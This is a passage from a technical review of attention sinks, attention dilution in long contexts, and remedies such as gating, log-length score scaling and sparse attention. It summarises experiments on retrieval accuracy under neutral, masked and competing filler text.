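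Over-mixing and the softmax constraint are compatible explanations. The constraint explains why an idle head needs a sink, and over-mixing could explain why a large model benefits from having so many idle heads.

### Why it is usually the first token

Xiao and colleagues thought the first token was easy to train as a sink because all later tokens can see it. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because when Gu and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window, the first visible token in a later window did not usually become a sink. Sinks don't require positional encodings, since they formed with all six schemes Gu and colleagues tried, including no encoding at all. They appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, so they are learned, unlike the early tokens' greater number of paths through the network.

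The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is always its own value vector, whereas every later token's output is normally an average of several. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (September 2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues propose that this unmixed state in the early layers helps to produce the sink, along with the few extremely large numbers that usually appear in the first token's representation.

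One test of the idea made the 16th token attend only to itself in every layer. A separate test gave the first token's key the RoPE rotation of a random later position. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink, using the 30% criterion and inputs without a marker.

| Model | 1st token, normal | 1st token, RoPE changed | 16th token, normal | 16th token, only attending to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
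| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Changing the rotation made little difference in most models. Forcing the 16th token to attend to itself created a new sink in all five models, though the sink was weak in Mistral.

Repeated tokens produce the unmixed state without any change to the attention weights. If the whole input is one word repeated, all the value vectors are the same and averaging them changes nothing. With this kind of input, every position in Llama-3.2-3B developed the unusually large numbers. When Kiya and colleagues inserted a different word at the second or third position, only the tokens before it showed the effect. Three of the five models showed this pattern consistently, but in Mistral and Pythia it was weaker and depended on the words chosen.

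The token's identity also matters. When the researchers swapped the marker with the 16th token, 76% of heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink on the relocated marker and 92% had one on the new first token (a head can count for both). In Mistral, the figures were 64% and 17%, so its sink depends mainly on the marker. Training may explain these differences. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always first. It had a sink in 91% of heads when the marker was present and in almost none when it was absent. A similar model trained without a fixed marker had a sink in 65% of heads, on whichever token came first.

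A sink can form on a token whose representation is mixed with information from earlier tokens. Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, and the sink moved mostly to the second token, which can attend to the first. Training data can therefore override the first token's advantage.

### Large weights and small influence

In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets a high attention score because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. In the example with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the first token has the largest weight, but because its value vector is short, it accounts for only 17% of the combined length of the three contributions.

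Attention maps can therefore show heavy weight on the start of the context even when the model makes little use of the opening text. If the first token is a marker, which can't contain information about the prompt, the weight on it doesn't show whether the model uses the first paragraph of a contract. A sink also doesn't in itself favour early passages over late ones, because within a head it reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor.

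Attention rollout makes the problem worse. Suppose that in every layer, each later token gives the first token an attention weight of 0.8. With rollout's fixed half-and-half mix, 40% of the influence that has not yet reached the first token moves there in each layer. After ten layers, only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, is left for all the other tokens, so rollout would attribute 99.4% of the prediction to a token that may have added almost nothing. Blank-out and tests of accuracy by position avoid this problem, so it does not cast doubt on the primacy seen in some models' accuracy tests.

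Some researchers dispute that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that sink representations carry information about the whole input and affect the output. This is more plausible for sinks later in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists punctuation and other tokens with little meaning among the sinks in language models. A full stop mid-document can attend to the sentence before it, so its representation can contain information that the first token's cannot.

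Zhu and colleagues also show that the first token can be made informative. They let the marker attend to the entire prompt in one layer, before the model generated anything. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this raised four models' average accuracy on four image benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points, with standard deviations of about one point. The marker also attracted less attention afterwards, which suggests that the change interfered with its usual role as a sink. The experiment shows that later tokens can read information from the sink's position, but not that an unmodified marker holds any.

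### Learned sinks, gates and hybrid models

The simplest architectural remedy is to give each head an explicit alternative to the first token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number $b$ to each head's softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}} .$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. If the exponentials of a head's scores for real tokens add up to 1 and $e^b$ is 9, those tokens receive 10% of the weight.

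*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in a pilot model with about 10 billion parameters. The learned sink absorbed much of the unused attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the researchers left the learned sink out of their final model. Xiao and colleagues had similarly found that a 160-million-parameter model with $b$ fixed at zero still needed several initial tokens in its cache.

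One possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every query. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the extra key that replaced the first-token sink produced a different score for each query, so a head could use it for some tokens and ignore it for others. A learned sink token at the start of every training sequence has the same flexibility, and the small model that Xiao and colleagues trained with one needed no other initial tokens.

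Gated attention lets a head switch off its output directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply the output $Y$ of each head by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW) .$$

Here $X$ is the current token's representation, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. In the researchers' comparison, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%.

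The gate also improved the models. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, more than adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere did. But most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on removing the sink. A gate on the value vectors instead of the output lowered perplexity to 5.82, although the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, according to figures Rizwan and colleagues reproduce from the study. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the non-linear step the gate adds between two matrix multiplications.

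After the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. However, RULER's overall score doesn't measure position bias.

Hybrid models replace most softmax layers with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers work this way, and the other 24 use gated attention over the full context. The linear layers produce no softmax weights, so a sink in the usual sense can occur only in the 24 gated attention layers. It is unknown whether Kimi K3 has one at its full length of a million tokens. Despite its title, the study by Rizwan and colleagues contains no measurements at that length. It proposes a test protocol for Kimi K3, in which the sink would count as fixed if it averaged below 5% at every length, and as not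 fixed if it averaged above 20% at any length.

Its measurements come from models with about a million parameters and inputs of at most 768 tokens. Gating reduced the sink only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs of the ungated model, which ranged from 9% to 46%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the Qwen study. The small hybrid models never learned the retrieval task, so they provide no evidence about position bias.

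The evidence on position bias in the gated model is inconsistent. At 768 tokens, the study's text reports that accuracy rises from about 22% when the answer is in the first tenth of the context to 50% when it is in the last tenth. But a table in the same study gives 35.7% for the first quarter and 35.9% for the last. It is still unclear whether removing a sink makes a model use its context more evenly.

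In the ungated model, the sink's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, largely because the softmax divided attention among more tokens. But it grew from about 30 times the average token's share to 97 times.

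## How each token's share of attention shrinks as the input grows

Attention dilution matters more for the evidence than for the attention sink. As the context grows, the evidence can lose nearly all its attention weight even if its score stays the same.

### One relevant token among many

Suppose that the evidence is a single token whose score exceeds the scores of the other $N-1$ tokens, the fillers, by the same gap $g$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the fillers' score gives

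$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + N - 1}.$$

Each filler token adds 1 to the softmax denominator. An evidence token whose score is 8 higher adds about 2,981. If all the other tokens are filler, the evidence gets about 75% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.3% in a context of a million.

| Tokens in context | Weight with a gap of 8 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
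| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for the gap:

$$g = \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Only the first term depends on length. For a token to keep any given share of attention, the gap must grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the context becomes ten times as long.

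If the evidence covers $R$ tokens, its total weight is $R e^g / (R e^g + N - R)$. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (Forde, 2026) tested this version on a synthetic recall task with eight relevant items. A softmax gate in the network set how much each token could pass on through a few shared hubs. The relevant items' share of the gate's capacity fell from 99.2% at 128 tokens to 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. A constant gap of 7.65 in the formula gives 99.3%, 67.3% and 6.0%, so the growing number of fillers explains nearly all of the decline. Accuracy at the same lengths fell from 98.3% to 84.0% and then 3.5%.

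A small share does not always ruin accuracy, though. In another network in Forde's comparison, which read the context into 16 fixed slots, the relevant share fell from 96.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 76.3%, possibly because the fillers partly cancelled each other out. The average of a million value vectors of length 1 that point in independent directions has a length of about 0.001, so evidence with a weight of 0.003 would still contribute about three times as much as all the fillers together. If the fillers' values point in similar directions, their combined contribution far exceeds that of the evidence.

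Position does not appear in the formula, so dilution alone favours neither end of the context. But it can magnify a positional bias from another source. Suppose a positional encoding lowers the score of distant evidence by 1, which reduces the gap from 8 to 7. In a context of 100 tokens, the evidence's weight falls from 0.97 to 0.92. In a context of 100,000 tokens, it falls from 0.029 to 0.011, a loss of more than 60%.

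### Why the gap can't keep growing

A trained model can't widen the gap indefinitely, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie within a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions, and attention only takes weighted averages, so the representations stay within some bounded region in every layer, however long the input. Queries and keys are therefore bounded too, and so are their scores. If $\delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible score, every weight in a context of $n$ tokens satisfies

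$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

As the input length $n$ grows, every attention weight in every head shrinks towards zero. RoPE doesn't prevent this, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged, so the attention scores stay bounded. The theorem doesn't apply to ALiBi, whose penalty on distant tokens grows without limit, but that penalty means ALiBi doesn't help when the evidence is far back.

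Researchers often measure dispersion by entropy, $H = -\sum \alpha \ln \alpha$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all tokens share it equally. Since no weight exceeds $e^\delta/n$, entropy is at least $\ln n - \delta$, and its ratio to $\ln n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. With a spread of $\delta = 5.7$, that number is at least 13 in a context of 4,000 tokens and at least 3,300 in a context of a million.

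The length at which dispersion becomes a problem depends on the spread of scores in each head, so the theorem alone doesn't give it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give no token more than 7% of its attention. But the largest spread was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 14.8, one token among a million could still receive 72% of the attention, and with a spread of 32.7, one token could receive nearly all of it at any practical length. The theorem therefore allows a few sharp heads to do the retrieval, even when the average head has dispersed.

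The researchers also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. As the sets grew, its attention weights became more even. Dilution may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the items came from the same distribution at every size, so larger sets also contained more items close to the maximum.

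According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), writing out more reasoning doesn't remove the need for a wider gap between the evidence's attention score and those of other tokens. A generated token can pass on the evidence only if it gave the evidence substantial weight. The one exception is that a token written midway through the reasoning may produce a query that matches the evidence better than the original question did.

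### When filler scores vary

Real fillers have unequal scores, so one of them may outscore the evidence by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse this risk with $N$ fillers whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They assume that the model does no better than a baseline when the evidence's weight falls below some threshold. To keep accuracy high as $N$ grows, the evidence's score must then be at least

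$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

plus a constant. This is roughly the highest score among $N$ random fillers, so the condition keeps the evidence from losing to the luckiest one. It rises slowly: with $\sigma = 1$, it is 3.7 for 1,000 fillers and 5.3 for a million.

Evidence that outscores every filler can still receive little attention, because its share also depends on the sum of the fillers' exponentials. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that with random scores, this sum is roughly the number of fillers times their average exponential. For normal scores that average is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.65 when $\sigma = 1$. Among a million such fillers, evidence with a score of 5.3 would receive about 0.01% of the attention, and it would need a score of 14.3 to receive half. The square-root condition is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for a large share here, and Ghaffari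 and colleagues describe the growing denominator as a second cause of failure.

Which requirement is stricter depends on how much the filler scores vary. In terms of $\sigma$, a result in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) for independent scores says that the evidence dominates if its score exceeds

$$\begin{cases} \ln N + \sigma^2/2 & \text{if } \sigma \le \sqrt{2\ln N},\\[1mm] \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} & \text{if } \sigma \ge \sqrt{2\ln N}. \end{cases}$$

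The outcome depends on the combined mass of ordinary fillers when filler scores vary little, and on the few highest-scoring fillers when they vary a lot. For a million tokens, the change happens at a standard deviation of 5.3. Gemma's average spread of 5.7 over 4,000 tokens would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.8 if its scores were normal. This is well below the changeover, so a typical head needs a gap that grows with $\ln N$. Competitors make both requirements harder to meet because their high scores aren't due to chance.

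### Measurements in trained models

Models need to attend to more tokens as the context grows. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) ranked tokens by attention weight in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and estimated how many of the top tokens a model must keep to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 5%. When the context was eight times as long, the models needed 4.1 to 6.6 times as many tokens to predict the same text. Some of the increase may reflect useful information in the additional context. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the estimates on one text collection were only 57 tokens for Llama and 78 for Qwen, but 504 for Gemma.

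Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,000 tokens, then measured attention entropy and retrieval accuracy at that length and longer ones. Their main comparison used a positional encoding that keeps only RoPE's faster rotations, so the models didn't encounter unfamiliar angles at longer lengths. With ordinary full attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,180 tokens instead of 85. Accuracy at finding a single hidden fact was 100% at 8,000 tokens, 99% at 16,000, 75% at 32,000 and 1% at 64,000.

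In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tracked the evidence's contribution at much greater lengths. They trained BlockSearch, a retriever based on the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to read a collection of documents and generate the identifying code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The documents could not attend to one another, and each began at the same RoPE position, so neither their order nor their distance from the query could explain a failure.

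The table compares BlockSearch with a dense retriever, which represents each document by a single vector, so documents don't compete for attention in a softmax. The accuracy columns give the percentage of queries whose top result was correct. The second column gives the length of the evidence's contribution to layer 19's output, relative to the length of the whole output, for MS MARCO queries.

| Documents | Evidence's relative contribution | BlockSearch, MS MARCO | Dense, MS MARCO | BlockSearch, HotpotQA | Dense, HotpotQA |
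|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 64.2 | 92.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 13.0 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 0.5 | 79.5 |

The layer's output shrank by only 36%, so the fillers did not cancel out. They replaced the evidence with a contribution of similar size.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution, but much of the decline on MS MARCO occurred because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. The dense retriever's accuracy also fell on that test, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell by a similar amount, from 95.0% to 16.2%, so its decline is weak evidence of dilution. The HotpotQA results are stronger evidence, because the dense retriever still reached 79.5% there while BlockSearch fell almost to zero.

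Besides dilution, BlockSearch also became worse at ranking the right document first as the number of documents grew. With 500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 scored the right document highest for 98% of MS MARCO queries. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. With 10,000 documents, then, the right document usually scored lower than at least one individual filler document, as well as lower than all the fillers combined.

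Small weights can also cause problems in low-precision arithmetic, which can represent only a limited number of different weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, found that 60 to 120 tokens shared each available weight value in a banking benchmark with contexts of 10,500 to 63,600 tokens. More tokens shared each value in longer contexts. Retrieval by content still worked well because the highest score was clearly above the rest.

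### Multiplying the scores by log N

Since the required gap grows with $\ln N$, the obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows in the same way. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi (2025) proposed in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by $c \ln N$, where the model learns the scale $c$. The evidence's weight becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{N^{cg}}{N^{cg} + N - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{1-cg}}.$$

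If $cg$ is above 1, the weight approaches 1 as the context grows. If $cg$ is below 1, the weight still falls, but more slowly. In the table, $c$ is 0.145, which leaves scores unchanged at 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Gap 8, ordinary | Gap 8, scaled | Gap 6, ordinary | Gap 6, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
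| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |

Nakanishi reports that models with Scalable-Softmax learned faster in pretraining and retrieved key information better in long contexts. Models that switched to it during or after pretraining gained part of the benefit. Results were less favourable in a later paper, *Softpick* (2025), which tested models on finding a passkey hidden in texts of five increasing lengths. Scalable-Softmax beat ordinary softmax 87.0% to 73.0% at the third length but lost 55.0% to 70.5% at the fourth, and both scored zero at the fifth.

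A small increase in sharpness can have a large effect, even without retraining. Hu and colleagues multiplied the queries of their full-attention model by

$$1 + 0.1\,\ln\frac{p}{8192}$$

at every position $p$ beyond 8,192. Scaling in exact proportion to $\ln p$ would require 0.111 instead of 0.1, so this is almost the factor that the dilution formula calls for. At 64,000 tokens, it raises scores by about 21%. It halved the rise in entropy and restored much of the lost accuracy, shown here in per cent.

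| Context | One fact, unscaled | One fact, scaled | Among similar facts, unscaled | Among similar facts, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| 32,000 | 75 | 100 | 4 | 97 |
| 64,000 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| 128,000 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 48 |

The improvement from scaling is the most direct evidence that dilution caused the failures, because the model's learned weights and the text stayed the same. Scaling helped much less on a third task, in which the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments. Accuracy was 54% at 8,000 tokens and at most 21% at the longer lengths, even with scaling.

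In the million-token study, Scalable-Softmax raised BlockSearch's accuracy on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 56.8%. A learned sink like the one in gpt-oss raised it only to 1.0%, because it can't make the evidence stand out from the fillers.

Theorists have proposed different growth rates for the factor. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find an abrupt change at $\log n$ in a simplified model. All token representations collapse towards one direction when the factor is smaller, while a larger factor makes each token attend only to itself, so no information moves between tokens. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes attention near $\log n$ as settling on a limited number of tokens that still depend on the content. Other analyses and methods have used factors from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

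Hayase and Karakida (2026) reconcile these rates in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* by counting how many tokens score within a given distance of the maximum. The closer together the top scores are, the larger the factor needed to separate them. Independent normal scores have a thin upper tail, so a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough. Because the required factor depends on how the scores are distributed, a single formula is unlikely to suit every head.

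All such factors preserve the ranking of the scores, which is a weakness when a filler token outscores the evidence. If the gap is 1, the evidence has 37% of the filler's weight, and doubling the scores reduces this to 14%. Veličković and colleagues therefore adjusted sharpness cautiously, according to the entropy of each set of weights. In their task of finding the largest item, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The small gains suggest that the network often failed to give the right item a high enough score.

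### Letting fewer tokens compete

Sparse attention instead gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. One version replaces softmax with a function called $\alpha$-entmax (this $\alpha$ is a setting, not a weight), which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets anything below it to zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if $k$ relevant tokens share the highest score, all fillers receive zero weight once the gap reaches

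$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}.$$

With one relevant token and $\alpha = 1.5$, a score gap of 2 gives that token all the weight at any length, whereas softmax would need a gap of 13.8 to give it even half the weight among a million tokens. In Forde's recall task, a gate of this type with $\alpha = 2$ kept accuracy at 97.4% with 262,144 tokens, compared with 3.5% for the softmax gate. But if the ranking is wrong and evidence scores 2 below a filler token, the evidence gets zero weight with $\alpha = 1.5$.

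Applying this function to every token is slow because the model must still compute every score. Faster designs divide the context into blocks, score a summary of each block and run ordinary attention only inside the highest-scoring blocks. If the model reads $k$ tokens, the entropy of its attention can't exceed $\ln k$. Ghaffari and colleagues note that a selector reduces the number of competitors from $N$ to $K$, but the model can't use evidence that the selector drops.

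Dispersion can also return when the model selects blocks. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they must all read the same blocks. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and InfLLMv2, two widely used block-selection methods, apply softmax to each head's block scores, combine the results and then pick the top blocks. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combined distribution disperses as the number of blocks grows. Averaging can't undo the dispersion in the individual heads, and the block scores end up so close together that small errors can change which blocks are selected.

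DashAttention therefore uses $\alpha$-entmax to choose the blocks, so the number of blocks varies from query to query. Huang and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to 16,000-token contexts with each of three methods, skipping about 75% of the context. On the RULER tests, DashAttention averaged 83.6%, InfLLMv2 78.9% and NSA 55.0%. Full attention scored highest, at 85.3%, so having fewer tokens compete did not improve the model's accuracy at this length.

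The results were different beyond the training length. Hu and colleagues compared full attention, DashAttention, NSA and HiLS, a block-selection method that three of the study's four authors helped develop. The table shows the rise in entropy between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy in finding a single fact, and how often a selector ranked the evidence among its eight best blocks in at least one layer.

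| Method | Rise in entropy | Accuracy, 8K | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Evidence in top eight, 8K | Evidence in top eight, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 100 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 85 | 13 | 0 | 90 | 22 |
| NSA | 0.22 | 89 | 25 | 9 | 84 | 35 |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

DashAttention's rising entropy is consistent with the theorem. The proof lets the number of selected blocks grow with the context, as long as it grows more slowly than the total number of blocks, and this only keeps entropy below a fixed fraction of $\ln n$. NSA reads a fixed number of blocks, so its entropy barely changed, yet it retrieved the fact only 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens. It still has to choose those blocks from a set that grows with the context, and it increasingly ranked other blocks above the one with the evidence.

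## When similar text draws attention from the evidence

Researchers disagree about what causes context rot. Some think length itself is the cause, so that even text that isn't distracting makes a model perform worse. Others think the cause is content, because a longer input usually contains more text that resembles the evidence and draws attention away from it. The two effects are hard to separate because lengthening an input also adds content.

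### What one competitor costs

The softmax denominator shows why content could matter more. Take again one evidence token that leads 999 unrelated tokens by 8 and so has a weight of 0.75. A near-copy that scores only 1 below the evidence adds $e^7$ to the denominator, as much as 1,097 unrelated tokens. In general, if the evidence leads ordinary filler by $g$ and a competitor by $h$, each competing token counts as

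$$e^{\,g-h}$$

filler tokens. Three such near-copies lower the evidence's weight to 0.41. It would take about 3,300 unrelated tokens to do the same.

Unrelated tokens also dilute attention, so the formula is consistent with both accounts when attention to the evidence falls. The accounts differ on whether a model also gets worse when attention to the evidence does not fall.

### Adding length without distraction

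The main case that length itself hurts performance comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler into short problems, between the evidence and the question. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and a simple task in which the model adds up three of 50 listed variables.

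In a separate run, the models had to recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same as without filler. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The researchers then replaced the essays with whitespace. Finally, they masked the filler, which hid it from attention but left the position numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

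| Task | Llama, essays | Llama, whitespace | Llama, masked | Mistral, essays | Mistral, whitespace | Mistral, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |

With masking, nothing competes with the evidence for attention, and the model is given the same tokens as in the short problem. Its scores still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task. But Llama's scores fell more with masking than with visible whitespace on all four tasks, which would be surprising if masking only removed a source of harm.

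Du and colleagues also placed the whitespace before the evidence, so that the question came directly after the evidence. The models lost between 7 and 20 points. Distance between the evidence and the question can't explain this loss, but dilution might, because 30,000 visible tokens now shared the softmax. Masking rules out dilution but leaves a large gap in positions between the evidence and the question, so neither test removes both possible causes.

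Perfect recitation also doesn't guarantee perfect retrieval when a model answers a question. A model can recite a problem by attending to it one word at a time, but on MMLU the models had to give the number of the correct option immediately. The recitation test doesn't measure how much attention the evidence received when they answered.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and nothing on variable sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The exception was Anthropic's Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so weaker reasoning probably wasn't the only cause. Claude may also have given answers in the wrong format.

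Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method removes both the extra length and the distracting text, so the improvement could come from removing either one.

### Neutral, competing and masked filler

A fair test of length needs visible filler that doesn't compete with the evidence. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, supplies one for retrieval. Each context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. Liu kept the length and the position of the statement fixed and varied only the filler:

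- Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- Competing filler was more statements in the same format, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.
- Masked filler was text that the model couldn't attend to, with all positions preserved.

The five models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, while competing statements reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.21. Accuracy with neutral filler also stayed high on three of the other models, though Liu reports this only up to 4,000 tokens. On the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, it had already fallen to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

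At 32,000 tokens, masking the random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, although the same numbers did no harm when they were visible. The question was equally far from the evidence in both cases, so distance alone can't be the cause. Liu attributes the harm to the gap that masking leaves, thousands of positions without tokens, because such gaps never occurred in training. Visible filler might also help by relaying information from the evidence, but the experiment doesn't test this. The harm varies between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking lowered the probability of the correct code by only about 10 to 33%.

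Liu also repeated the masking test on MMLU with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Du and colleagues' result is therefore reproducible, but it can't be attributed to length alone.

The case for competition also has a flaw. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some competing statements gave a different code for the same noun. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 7730, the text offers no way to choose between them, so even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one such contradiction and 0.97 to 1.00 without any. Statements about other nouns hardly reduced accuracy, although they had the same format as the evidence.

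Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, and those of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 on average. The fall to between 0.11 and 0.21 therefore comes at least partly from questions with no single right answer. It doesn't show how well the model would find a unique fact among thousands of similar ones.

### Does attention predict the errors?

Liu also measured the attention the evidence received in each trial, $a^*$, averaged over the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence when there was no filler. The loss is the drop in the log-probability of the correct code relative to the context without filler. Across 126,473 trials, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context's length explained only 2 to 8%.

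In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention to the evidence fell to about 0.35, and then the loss rose steeply. This could explain why a model tolerates some dilution of attention and then fails over a fairly narrow range of lengths.

The comparison favours attention partly because Liu's main analysis covers only lengths from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and a factor that varies little can't explain much variance. But the result was similar from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with attention explaining about a third of the variance in two models and length at most 3%.

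A more serious limitation is that the measure is correlational, because Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed. Most of the loss came from contradictions, and a model that chooses a rival code will attend less to the one Liu counts as correct. In contexts without contradictions, where losses were small, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance.

### Hard distractors at a fixed length

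Tests can avoid contradictory evidence by using distracting passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) mixed such passages with easier filler while keeping the total length fixed. A search system picked Wikipedia passages related to each question, and a language model removed any that gave the answer. The easier filler was either a few simple sentences repeated or random Wikipedia passages.

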